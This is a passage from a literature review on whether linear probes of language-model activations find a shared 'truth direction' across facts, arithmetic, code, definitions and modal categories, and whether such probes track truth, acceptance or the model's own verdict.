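Each arithmetic set has 1,000 equations, and each city set has between 1,594 and 2,000 statements. Half of each set is true. The false equations are off by 1 to 10, so the size of the result doesn't reveal which ones they are. All the city tasks, including the counting tasks, draw on the same geographic knowledge, such as where Munich is, so a lack of that knowledge is unlikely to explain a probe's failure on the counting tasks.

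The researchers fitted probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters each, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Google's Gemma family. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct unless stated otherwise.

### Sums become readable later than facts

Probes trained on single facts were almost perfect from layer 4 of 32. Negated facts, pairs of facts and counting over two cities also became readable in the early to middle layers. Arithmetic became readable much later. At layer 12, a probe trained and tested on one-step sums had an AUROC of only about 0.65.

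Counting over five or six cities followed the arithmetic pattern, although the statements are about geography. Counting over two cities did not, probably because the model can check that exactly two of Paris and Marseille are in France just by confirming both facts, as it would for an ordinary "and" sentence. Lengthening the list to three cities lowered the AUROC from nearly 1 to about 0.8, and adding a fourth and fifth made little further difference.

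A probe at an early layer could easily make it seem that the model represents factual truth but not mathematical truth, because the model may not have finished the arithmetic by that layer.

### From sums to facts

At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest city tasks when the model just read each statement. When the prompt instead asked whether the statement was correct and ended with "Answer:", the average rose to 1.0 across three wordings of the question. Probes trained on two-step sums improved even more, from weak transfer to an AUROC of 0.96.

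The perfect score may partly reflect the model's preparation to answer. After "Answer:", the model is about to write a word like "Yes" or "No", and the activation there probably contains information about that word. A direction that represents "about to say yes" would work equally well for cities and sums. Two controls fit this interpretation. When the researchers kept the question but removed "Answer:", the truth directions were again very similar to those found without a question. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with a string of unrelated words, transfer was no better than without a prompt. The 0.96 is therefore better evidence of a shared direction for statement truth, because the model had no question to answer.

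Marks and Tegmark's older results support the same conclusion. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their probes with classifiers that use only a sentence's wording. Probes trained on comparisons like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were 97% accurate on sentences about the meanings of Spanish words, in both the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models. The wording-only classifier was 49% accurate. It was almost certain to fail because the two sets of sentences share few words, but the comparison does rule out a shared quirk of phrasing as the reason for the probes' accuracy.

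Transfer from facts to sums may not be as good as the reverse. Poulis and colleagues plot it but don't discuss it. Their variance measurements give a reason to expect an asymmetry, because truth affects activations much more for facts than for sums. At layer 25, the truth direction for single facts accounts for 17% of the variation between statements, compared with 1% for one-step sums.

Suppose that each activation has two numbers, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 on each. True facts average (1, 3) and false ones (−1, −3), while true sums average (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0). The first number is a truth feature that facts and sums share, and the second matters only for facts. Difference-of-means probes would then perform as follows:

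| Trained on | AUROC on facts | AUROC on sums |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Sums | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The sum probe transfers without loss because it uses only the shared feature. The fact probe relies mostly on the second number, which is pure noise for sums. If we saw only the 0.67, we might conclude that factual and mathematical truth have little in common, even though the model uses the same feature for both.

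### Recalling and computing

Transfer to harder tasks was much worse. The probe trained on one-step sums lost a lot of accuracy on two-step sums and even more on three-step sums. Training on two-step sums didn't solve the problem, since that probe stayed below 0.65 on three-step sums. A probe trained on counting over two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on counting over five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city task. The same limits appeared in all four models.

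Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly when a model can recall the answer, and fail when it has to compute and store intermediate results. On this view, whether a statement requires computation matters more than whether it is factual or mathematical. "Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany" is factual by any of the earlier tests, but checking it takes a calculation, and probes perform on it much as they do on a long sum.

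One-step sums become readable late, like the tasks that need computation, but probes trained on them transfer to simple facts. Perhaps checking them takes less computation than it seems. Rejecting "37 + 15 = 58" only requires recalling that 7 + 5 ends in 2. Checking the last digit would catch roughly nine in ten of the false addition, subtraction and multiplication equations, because most errors change that digit. But the same check works for many two-step sums, so it doesn't explain why those are so much harder.

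Another possibility is that the shared direction represents whether the model has computed a statement to be true or false. A small model has usually worked out whether a one-step sum is correct by layer 25, but it may never do so for a three-step sum in a single pass. The probes trained on two-step sums support this explanation. With a question in the prompt, they reached 0.96 on simple facts, so two-step sums contain enough signal to find a direction that works for facts. They did badly on three-step sums because, as the researchers put it, the activations for true and false statements there "remain highly entangled", so even a good direction can't separate them.

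Counting over five cities is harder to explain this way. A probe trained on that task reached 0.82, so the activations contain information about whether the count is right, but most of it lies off the direction that works for two cities. One untested explanation is that the model has only a rough estimate of how many German cities are in the list, and stores it differently from a definite judgment. A rough estimate would still be enough to reject some wrong counts.

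Harder statements are also longer, and the researchers could not rule out an effect of length. They also did not check whether the models could solve the harder problems when asked. The models had to judge a finished equation without any working, whereas most current models write out intermediate steps before they answer a multi-step problem. A probe applied after those steps might classify three-step sums as accurately as one-step ones.

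### When the model answers the question itself

Azizian and colleagues studied answer correctness instead. They had language models answer questions from seven datasets, used another language model to mark the answers against a key, and trained probes to predict the marks from the activation at the end of each answer. Three datasets test general knowledge (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), one tests reading comprehension (SQuAD) and one covers biology (BioASQ). The other two test mathematics, SVAMP with simple arithmetic problems and GSM8K with longer word problems.

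Azizian and colleagues found that probes transferred between the general-knowledge sets but not to or from the mathematical ones. The biology set was isolated too, even though its questions are factual. If isolation shows that mathematical correctness has its own direction, it should show the same for biological correctness, which few people would call a separate kind of correctness. They attribute the pattern to how similar the tasks are.

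Training on more tasks didn't help. The researchers fitted a single probe to six datasets and tested it on the seventh. They also tried to rebuild the seventh dataset's probe as a weighted sum of the other six, but the result was still worse than a probe trained on the seventh dataset. A classifier with 16 small neural networks and a gate that controls how they are combined did no better on a new dataset than a linear probe trained on the same six.

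They also tried to make the probes safe to use on an unfamiliar dataset by adjusting the cut-off for accepting an answer, aiming to accept at most 30% of wrong answers. With the default cut-off, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases. The strictest method reduced the average to 9%, but it accepted only 24% of correct answers.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) studied five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They computed a direction for each of several benchmarks by averaging the difference between the activations for right and wrong answers to fifty questions, then measured the angles between these directions. They reported that the directions for school science, biology and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, were nearly at right angles to each other. They concluded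 that models have independent directions for different notions of a correct answer.

The paper's own transfer results give a reason to doubt this, at least for science and biology. In a small Qwen model, the cosine similarity between the science and biology directions was below 0.16. Yet using the science direction to select biology answers was about 20 percentage points more accurate than using the model's own probabilities. Small samples also make directions look less alike, because random error in each estimate pushes their cosine towards zero. None of these benchmarks is dedicated to mathematics, so the paper is at most indirect evidence about it.

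### Difficulty looks different in different subjects

Part of the conflict between these results and those for statements comes from using plain cosine similarity, which Ying and colleagues showed can be low even for probes that give nearly the same scores. But the choice of measure can't explain the poor transfer.

A more important difference is in the data. A set of true and false statements usually contains a true and a false version of each claim. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Egypt" are about equally hard to judge, so a probe can't succeed by detecting hard subjects. A model's own wrong answers cluster on hard questions, so a probe can do well by detecting difficulty, without any information about whether a particular answer is right.

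*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested whether a probe on a model's activations could predict correctness on questions from categories with very different success rates (62%, 33% and 20%). The probe did at most about 3 percentage points better than the best predictor that used only features of the prompt, such as the question's category. On obscure questions, it did 2.5 points worse. The paper points out that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, and a model need not represent that relation.

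Questions are also hard for different reasons in different subjects. A trivia question may be hard because few texts mention the person it asks about, while a word problem may be hard because it has five steps. A probe that learned to recognize obscure names would be useless on word problems, even if the model used the same direction for factual and mathematical correctness.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2026) suggests a related reason for poor transfer. Cheang, Chan and colleagues found that some wrong answers have activations that largely overlap with those of right answers, while others form separate, easily detected clusters. They conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model has recalled knowledge, rather than whether its answer is true. If so, a probe trained on factual answers would partly detect recall. It would be of little use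 in arithmetic, where a model can know every number in the problem and still make a mistake.

### The model's verdict on its own answers

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested whether correctness probes transfer between mathematics and factual recall, while controlling for difficulty. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered each mathematical problem and each question about film actors eight times. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu kept one right answer and one wrong answer. The model then judged both answers in a separate step, and Lu discarded the pairs in which either judgement was uncertain.

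Usually a model accepts its right answers and rejects its wrong ones, so a probe for correctness and a probe for the model's own verdict would look the same. The informative cases are the conflicts. For example, a model might answer that 14 × 14 is 197 and then, with 86% confidence, judge this to be correct. There are four groups of answers:

| | Model accepts it | Model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
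| **Right answer** | A | B |
| **Wrong answer** | C | D |

With $\mu$ for the average activation of each group, Lu defined a judgement direction and a correctness direction:

$$W_{\text{judge}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\mu_C - \mu_D)\big], \qquad W_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_A - \mu_C) + (\mu_B - \mu_D)\big]$$

The judgement direction compares answers the model accepts with answers it rejects, holding correctness fixed. The correctness direction compares right answers with wrong ones, holding the model's judgement fixed. Adding them gives $\mu_A - \mu_D$, the difference between right answers that the model accepts and wrong answers that it rejects. A researcher who used only these two groups would find a mixture of the two directions.

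Lu then fitted both directions in one subject and tested them on the conflicts in the other. The judgement direction should rank group C above group B, and the correctness direction should rank B above C. The AUROCs, averaged over the middle and later layers, were:

| Model | Judgement, maths to films | Correctness, maths to films | Judgement, films to maths | Correctness, films to maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
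| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

The judgement direction transferred in every case, but the correctness direction always scored below chance. An ordinary difference of means between right and wrong answers, calculated without using the model's judgements, also ranked wrong answers the model had accepted above right answers it had rejected in all eight tests. The pattern remained after Lu adjusted for the length of the responses and the probability the model assigned to them.

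Scores below chance suggest that the "correctness" direction is a weaker version of the judgement direction. For example, a model might represent only its confidence in its answers, with group averages of 3 for A, 2 for C, −2 for B and −3 for D. It is slightly more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, whether it accepts or rejects them. The correctness direction is then ½[(3 − 2) + (−2 + 3)] = 1, which points towards higher confidence. It gives C a score of 2 and B a score of −2, which reverses their correct order. We would expect results like Lu's if the models' activations contained little information about correctness beyond their own confidence.

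Mathematical and factual answers seem to share a direction, but it tracks which answers the model accepts. The direction shared by mathematical and factual statements may also track acceptance. The model almost always classifies statements like "Paris is in France" and "37 + 15 = 52" correctly, so the experiments can't separate acceptance from truth.

Lu's test covers only confident verdicts on questions that a model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. The conflicts are unusual by design, so we can't use them to estimate how often a probe would go wrong in ordinary use. There was also one exception: in Llama-3.1-8B, the correctness direction did work on new mathematical problems, slightly better than the judgement direction, though it didn't transfer to films.

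### Differences that remain unexplained

If models use the same direction to represent their judgments of correctness in different subjects, we would expect some transfer between subjects in Azizian and colleagues' experiment, because those judgments are usually better than guesses. Signs of difficulty may have masked the transfer, or the models may have judged their own answers poorly in some subjects. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question.

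Task format is another possible cause. Azizian and colleagues read activations at the end of free answers, which could be a few words for trivia and several lines of working for a word problem. Armstrong and colleagues found that format can matter even within factual questions. When they used their science direction to choose among a model's written answers to trivia questions, the chosen answers were correct 35.3% of the time, slightly less often than the model's default answers (36.0%). They attribute this to the mismatch between short, uniform answers and free text.

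Nobody seems to have tested the same arithmetic both as statements for a model to judge and as questions for it to answer. A researcher could have a model judge the statement "37 + 15 = 52", and separately have it answer "What is 37 + 15?" and judge its own answer, then repeat both tests with equally difficult statements and questions about cities. If probes transferred from sums to cities for statements but not for answers, the difference would have to come from answering rather than from arithmetic.

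### Programs that do what someone asked

Code is a useful comparison because whether it is correct depends on what was requested. Suppose the task is to sum the odd numbers at even positions in a list. A program that sums the odd numbers at odd positions runs without an error and returns a number, but it is wrong. It would have been right if the task had specified odd positions. Whoever sets the task chooses the specification, much as a community chooses the rules of a game, but whether a program meets that specification is a mathematical question.

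Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B, which solved 40% of them at the first attempt. A probe on the last word of the prompt predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.88. Prompt length alone reached 0.66, but the probe still reached 0.84 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length. Because the model had not yet written any code, the probe can't have detected that a program was correct and must have measured something like the model's chance of success. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, and Di Cicco did not control for difficulty.

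Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, probed four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on finished programs. Earlier work had compared correct programs with a language model's failed attempts, which differ in style and method as well as correctness. To isolate the mistake, Ribeiro and colleagues made a single small change to a correct program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and kept the altered version only if it failed the task's tests.

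On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks that use external software libraries, directions found this way separated new correct programs from their altered copies 83% of the time. When used to pick the correct program from four independently written candidates, the same directions succeeded on only 20% of tasks, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Directions trained on real failed attempts at the same benchmark succeeded on 57%. Some of the gap came from reading the wrong layer, since choosing the layer on real candidates raised the 20% to 33%. The gap was much smaller on HumanEval, a set of 164 simpler tasks, where the original directions succeeded on 48% and those trained on real failed attempts succeeded on 53%.

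Rewriting the faulty programs in a different style before training made almost no difference. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that distinguishing a program from a damaged copy of itself is a different task from judging an independently written attempt.

Neither paper tested whether a direction for correct code also works on facts or sums. But the BigCodeBench result shows that a probe can fall below chance when transferred between altered copies and independent attempts, even though both are Python programs written for the same tasks and both count as wrong because they fail the tests. A probe's failure to transfer from word problems to trivia is therefore weak evidence that a model represents mathematical and factual correctness differently.

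## Do models also register which kind of truth or falsehood a statement has?

Besides whether a statement is true, a model's activations reflect whether it describes an impossible event or merely an unlikely one, and whether it is about a real city or an invented one. It is much less clear whether they also distinguish definitional truths from factual ones, because nobody seems to have compared the two while holding the subject matter constant. The answer affects how much harm a shared truth direction can do, because a second probe could recover the kind of correctness if the activations contain it.

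### The argument from unlabelled text

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that language models can't tell truths of meaning from truths of fact. They are defending the philosopher Robert Brandom's theory that the meaning of a word lies in the inferences people make with it. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore had objected that this theory counts too much as meaning. If people infer that brown cows are dangerous, that reflects a fact about brown cows and not the meanings of "brown" and "cow". Arai and Tsugawa reply that the objection depends on a distinction that models have no way to draw. Their argument goes roughly like this:

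1. Truths of meaning, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", and truths of fact appear in training text with no label to say which is which.
2. A model learns both by the same mechanism, from patterns in how people use words.
3. A model trained only on text has no access to the facts that make the second sort true.
4. So a model can't tell the two sorts apart.

They also cite Quine's doubts about whether the distinction exists, but if he is right, there is no distinction for the model to miss. Even then, people treat some sentences as definitions, and a model could learn which ones.

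The first premise is true of explicit labels, but text contains many indirect ones, such as "by definition" and "it turns out that". People support claims about cows with reports and statistics, but they don't survey bachelors to find out whether any are married. When someone gets a definition wrong, others reply, "that's not what the word means". A model could predict such text better if it tracked which kind of statement it was processing. This also weakens the third premise, since a model doesn't need access to the facts about cows to learn that people argue about cows by citing evidence.

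The second premise doesn't support the conclusion either, because one learning mechanism can produce several distinctions. Grammar is a good test because models learn about both ungrammatical and implausible sentences by predicting words, from text that labels neither. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 ordinary sentences and made damaged copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a linear probe to separate the originals from the damaged copies in six models without instruction training.

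The probe beat the models' own sentence probabilities on human-curated English grammar tests, but did worse than them on pairs of grammatical sentences that differed only in plausibility. If the models had represented only a general sense that something was wrong with a sentence, we would expect the probe to do well on both. The probe also worked in other languages. In Gemma-2-9B, the English-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.83 on Swedish sentences, compared with 0.66 for sentence probability. The probe needed labels, but the models had learned to distinguish grammaticality from plausibility without them. A lack of labels therefore doesn't prevent a model from distinguishing definitions from facts, though no one has yet shown that any model does.

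### Separating the kind from the topic

A model's activations probably preserve the difference between a typical sum and a typical fact about a city, because a statement's topic is often a good clue to its kind of correctness. Mathematical statements are usually about numbers, and factual ones are often about places or people. A probe could therefore tell "37 + 15 = 52" from "Paris is in France" just by detecting digits.

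However, detecting a topic isn't the same as detecting what makes a statement correct. "Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany" contains a number but is factual. The same problem affects the kind-specific directions that Ying and colleagues found by erasure, which might reflect the topics or the style of each set. A better test would use definitional and factual statements about the same things:

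| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **By definition** | All bachelors are unmarried | Some bachelors are married |
| **As a matter of fact** | Some bachelors are rich | All bachelors are rich |

Each row and each column contains one "all" and one "some", so neither word indicates the kind or the truth value. A researcher could subtract the average activation of the bottom row from that of the top row and test the resulting direction on other nouns, such as "widow" or "nephew". The word "unmarried" could still indicate that a sentence is definitional, but the researcher could add factual sentences that use it, such as "Some nurses are unmarried".

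### From ovens to sighs

The most thorough study of a related distinction is about events. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for directions that separate four categories, using sentences based on ones from Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*:

| Category | Meaning | Baking a cake inside... | Chilling a drink using... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | Possible and commonplace | an oven | ice |
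| Improbable | Possible but unusual | an airfryer | snow |
| Impossible | Against a law of nature | a freezer | fire |
| Inconceivable | Makes no sense in any possible world | a sigh | yesterday |

Hu and colleagues found that people sort these events into the four categories quite consistently. People rated the likelihood of impossible and inconceivable events equally low, near zero, so they must have used something other than perceived likelihood to tell the two apart.

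Lepori and colleagues ran a model on matched sentences, such as "Someone baked a cake inside an oven" and "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer", and recorded the activations at the final full stop. They then computed a difference-of-means direction for each pair of the four categories, which gave six "modal difference vectors". To classify a new pair of sentences, they projected both activations onto the relevant vector and checked whether the two scores were in the right order. For comparison, they also classified the pairs by the probability the model gave each sentence, assuming that sentences about more possible events would be more probable.

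They also tested the vectors on three other collections of sentences, whose events were unlikely or impossible for different reasons. The original impossible events broke laws of physics, while the new ones included a person about to be born with two wings. In models with at least two billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability at telling apart every pair of categories tested, sometimes by a wide margin. The results for smaller models were mixed, and sentence probability was better at telling probable events from inconceivable ones.

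Two of the collections contained pairs designed to be misleading. In one, both sentences used the same words in a different order, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In the other, the nonsensical sentence used words that fit the topic better. For example, replacing "microscope" with "traveler" in "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" makes the sentence sensible, but "traveler" suits the topic less well. Comparing sentence probabilities gave systematically wrong results on the second type, while the vectors were reliable on both. Familiar wording is therefore a poor explanation of what the vectors detect.

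The distinctions emerged in the same order as models got larger, as training went on, and from earlier to later layers:

1. Inconceivable events separated from all the others.
2. Probable events separated from impossible ones.
3. Probable events separated from improbable ones.
4. Improbable events separated from impossible ones.

Young children also find the last distinction difficult. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the first distinction may emerge early because word patterns reveal it, as when a verb such as "bake" restricts which nouns can follow.

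The vectors also reflect differences of degree. The researchers used each event's scores on three of the vectors to predict how many people would call it possible, and compared this with predictions from sentence probability. For Gemma-2-9B, some of the results were:

| Someone is about to stay awake for... | People who said "possible" | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
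|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

### A sigh is not a four-sided triangle

None of the four categories corresponds to a kind of correctness. "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh" is a category mistake, because a sigh isn't the sort of thing that can have a cake inside it. "A triangle has four sides" isn't a category mistake, because triangles do have sides and only the number is wrong. The same is true of "37 + 15 = 53", where the answer is wrong but is still a number. A direction that detects category mistakes might therefore not distinguish these two sentences from ordinary ones. The difference between improbable and impossible events doesn't separate the kinds of correctness either, since it depends on the laws of nature, which people discovered by observation.

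Lepori and colleagues define a statement's modal category as whether it could, could not or must be true, but they didn't test any statements that must be true, so their results can't show whether a model distinguishes "All bachelors are unmarried" from "Some bachelors are rich".

Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, came closer by including false statements that conflict with the meanings of their words, such as one about a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. Lee asked Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to classify 85 sentences as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. It labelled 58 as paradoxical, including half of the 24 contradictions. A linear probe separated the coherent sentences from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where chance is 0.5. Lee concludes that the model detects a problem with a sentence more readily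 than it identifies the kind of problem.

This conclusion depends partly on the model's tendency to use the word "paradox", which may come from its training in conversation. The study also covered only 17 basic cases, and all its coherent sentences were control versions written to remove the problem. It didn't compare contradictions with ordinary false statements such as "Paris is in Egypt", so it doesn't show whether the model distinguishes definitional from factual falsehood.

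### True, false and neither

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) studied a different third category in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They collected true and false statements about city locations, the uses of medicines and word definitions. They then added statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and labelled these "neither" because no model could have learned whether they were true.

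The researchers trained three linear probes on each of 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each probe separated one class of statement (true, false or "neither") from the other two, and the researchers combined the three into a single classifier. The probes could use every token of a statement, but training favoured the tokens that determine whether it is true, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". Ordinary two-class probes often classified the invented statements as true or false with high confidence, even after the researchers added an option to abstain.

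They graded the classifier by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. These are the averages over the 16 models:

| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.963 | 0.624 | 0.633 |
| Medicines | 0.818 | 0.790 | 0.698 |
| Definitions | 0.896 | 0.723 | 0.868 |

Training on definitions worked better on cities than on new definitions, but training on cities worked much worse on definitions. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad attribute this to the variety of topics in the definitions set.

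The gap is even larger than it looks, because part of each score comes from recognizing invented words. With the proportions in these datasets, a classifier that recognized every "neither" statement but guessed at random between true and false would have an MCC of about 0.42 on cities and 0.55 on definitions. To score 0.896 on cities, it would need to classify about 91% of the real city statements correctly, but to score 0.633 on definitions, it would need only about 59% of the real definitions. The city-trained classifier may therefore be little better than chance at telling true definitions from false ones.

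This doesn't show that the models represent definitional and factual truth differently. Many of the definitions involve rare words ("Corsage is a synonym of a nosegay"), so the models may not have learned whether they are true. Even the classifier trained on definitions was less accurate on them than on cities. A claim that two words are synonyms is also a factual claim about how English speakers use them, so some of the "definitions" are not definitional truths.

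The "neither" signal shows that the activations contain information about whether the model has encountered something before. This isn't a kind of truth either, and a single truth score leaves it out.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that truth and falsehood are not opposites inside the models, since the "true" and "false" probes don't point in exactly opposite directions. But adding a third class would produce this result even if they were opposites. Suppose that true statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and "neither" statements at (0, 3). The direction from the average of the other two classes to the true statements is

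$$(1, 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(-1, 0) + (0, 3)\big] = (1.5, -1.5).$$

The corresponding direction for false statements is (−1.5, −1.5), which is at right angles to the direction for true statements. The true and false statements lie at opposite ends of one axis, but the probes look less opposed because both point partly away from the "neither" class.

### Are definitions harder to dislodge?

If a model registered that a statement was true by definition, we might expect it to keep accepting the statement whatever else it was told. If Paris moved to Italy, many facts about France would change, but bachelors would still be unmarried. Two studies of the same three topics give some idea of whether a model's acceptance of definitions is more stable.

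Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, put 100 statements about fictional or invented things in front of a true statement and asked 21 models to judge it. They counted how many of the true statements that a model had accepted on their own it now rejected. The median results for cities and definitions were:

| Statements placed first | Cities rejected | Definitions rejected |
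|---|---|---|
| About well-known fictional things | 27% | 34% |
| About invented things, with names resembling real ones | 51% | 49% |
| About invented things, with names resembling fictional ones | 53% | 67% |

Definitions were no more stable than facts about cities, and in two of the three conditions they were less stable.

The researchers also ran a version of the test with probes. They relabelled the fictional or invented statements as true and trained a new probe on the existing activations, without showing the models the extra statements. With the new probe, less than 2% of the true statements about cities and less than 8% of the definitions were no longer classified as true, so relabelling barely moves the boundary around real truths. The test didn't measure how reading the extra statements changes a model's activations, so it can't establish that the models' internal judgments stay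 firm while their answers change.

A measure from September 2026 gives each belief a degree of stability. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that a stable belief should remain probable when combined with anything else the believer hasn't rejected. For a statement $P$ that a model accepts, they define

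$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of statements } x},$$

where $x$ ranges over the other statements on the topic that the model doesn't consider false, and $t$ is a threshold for belief. To estimate $\Pr(P \mid x)$, they apply a probe to the sentence "Given *x*, *P*". If $P$ stays above the threshold with four out of five such statements, its stability is 0.8.

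Across 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the typical stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for definitions and 0.71 for medicines. Cities were the most stable topic in 11 of the models. Definitions were again not especially stable, but the numbers are hard to compare across topics. The threshold for each topic is the lowest probability of truth among the statements that the probe classifies as true, so one borderline statement can lower it for the whole topic. A second way of estimating the conditional probabilities gave scores closer to 1, although it ranked the statements similarly. The definitions also included the same obscure words and loose synonyms as before, which could make them unstable regardless of how the models treat definitions in general.

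The researchers then checked whether stability predicted behaviour. They paired statements that a model accepted with similar probability but that differed in stability, and had a user challenge its answer on each three times. The model's confidence changed more on the less stable statements in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and topic. The pattern is fairly consistent but weak, since the 95% confidence interval included zero in 24 combinations and was entirely negative in one.

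### Information a model contains and information it uses

A probe can find information that has no effect on what the model does. That may not matter for sorting statements into kinds, since a second probe would work either way, but it matters for the claim that a model treats definitional and factual truths differently. The stability results don't settle that claim, because a correlation between a probe's scores and a model's behaviour could have a common cause, such as how well the model has learned the subject.

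Steering is a more direct test. Lepori and colleagues added their vectors to the activations of two small models while the models completed 30 unfinished sentences. Without steering, Gemma-2-2B continued "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon". Steering towards the impossible produced "video game", and steering towards the inconceivable produced "smile". On average, the unsteered model assigned lower probability to the continuations as the steering target went from improbable to impossible to inconceivable, as expected. But many completions missed the target. In one case, Llama-3.2-3B was steered towards the inconceivable and wrote about someone hitting a ball with a bat. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. They compared steering only with no steering, so adding a random vector of the same size might also have made the continuations less probable.

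Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used a stricter comparison. They stopped a model just before the end of a true statement ("The city of Riga is in"), shifted its activation both ways along the truth direction, and measured the effect on the probabilities of the correct ending ("Latvia") and a random ending. At the stronger setting, the two effects differed significantly in 41 of 48 combinations of model and topic, compared with 24 for a difference-of-means direction.

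This is good evidence that the models use something along that direction, but it may not be truth. A random ending usually makes no sense, so a direction for sensible continuations could pass the test. "Estonia" would have been a better comparison than a random word. The test also counted a significant difference of either sign as a success. The researchers steered only with the direction for true statements, so they didn't test whether the models use the "neither" signal.

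To test whether a model uses the kind of correctness a statement has, researchers could first look for a direction that separates definitional from factual statements, as in the example with bachelors. They could then ask the model both "Is this true?" and "Could this have been otherwise?" about each statement. If the model uses the distinction, pushing its activations along the new direction should change its answer to the second question but not the first. Pushing them along the truth direction should mainly change its answer to the first.

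Similar work on moral questions suggests that this is feasible. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) wrote questions that appealed either to rules or to consequences, and balanced them so that each framing was paired equally often with permitting and forbidding an action. Shi found separate directions for the two framings in three models, and steering with them changed the models' behaviour.

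## Can a probe tell what is true from what is accepted or expected?

A probe can tell truths from claims that people accepted in the past, but many probes fail when the prompt makes a false answer the expected one. This matters for conventions because acceptance helps make a verdict under a convention correct, as the example of Swedish traffic showed, but doesn't make a factual statement true. A probe that followed acceptance would therefore look accurate on conventions and uncontroversial facts, and fail only on popular errors.

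### Truth, acceptance and the reliable speaker

A shared direction might follow truth itself, acceptance by people in general or by the people a text is about, or what a reliable speaker would write. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed the third possibility in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* to explain how a model could separate truth from falsehood when its training text contains both and labels neither. They suggest that writers who are right about one subject tend to be right about others, and also share features such as a formal style. A model can therefore predict text better if it works out whether a writer is reliable. Joshi and colleagues call the reliable writers' shared features a truthful persona.

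Their evidence from a real model is mixed. They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions. The share of truthful answers to the other questions, which were about unrelated facts, rose from 39% to 74%. Training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. However, many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so the model may have learned to answer "no" more often. On a separate set of misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

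Joshi and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on equations by simulated writers. Each operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers picked one at random to call "true". Some writers used the "true" meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and others used it at most 20% of the time. A linear probe could predict whether a model was about to give a "true" answer, even for operators the probe had not seen in training. The probe did worse when each writer was reliable on a different set of operators.

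In this experiment, 5 is the right answer only because of how one group of writers uses a symbol, so "truth" here is a convention. This suggests that a model can develop a general signal for correctness by tracking a group of speakers, even when there is no truth beyond that group's practice. The experiment doesn't show that large models do this. Joshi and colleagues say they don't know which features make up the persona, or whether those features are spurious.

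The three candidates agree on most ordinary sentences and differ on a few unusual ones:

| Statement | Truth | Acceptance | Reliable speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct spelling | High | High | High |
| A popular error | Low | High | Low |
| The right answer to a long sum nobody has done before | High | No prediction | High |
| A mistake found in most good textbooks | Low | High | High |
| A well-known truth in an unreliable writer's text | High | High | Lower |

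A probe could also track what the people in a particular conversation accept, rather than what is generally accepted, or what the current speaker is likely to say, rather than what a reliable speaker would say. Most experiments have tested these local alternatives, because a prompt can change them easily.

### When a false answer is the expected one
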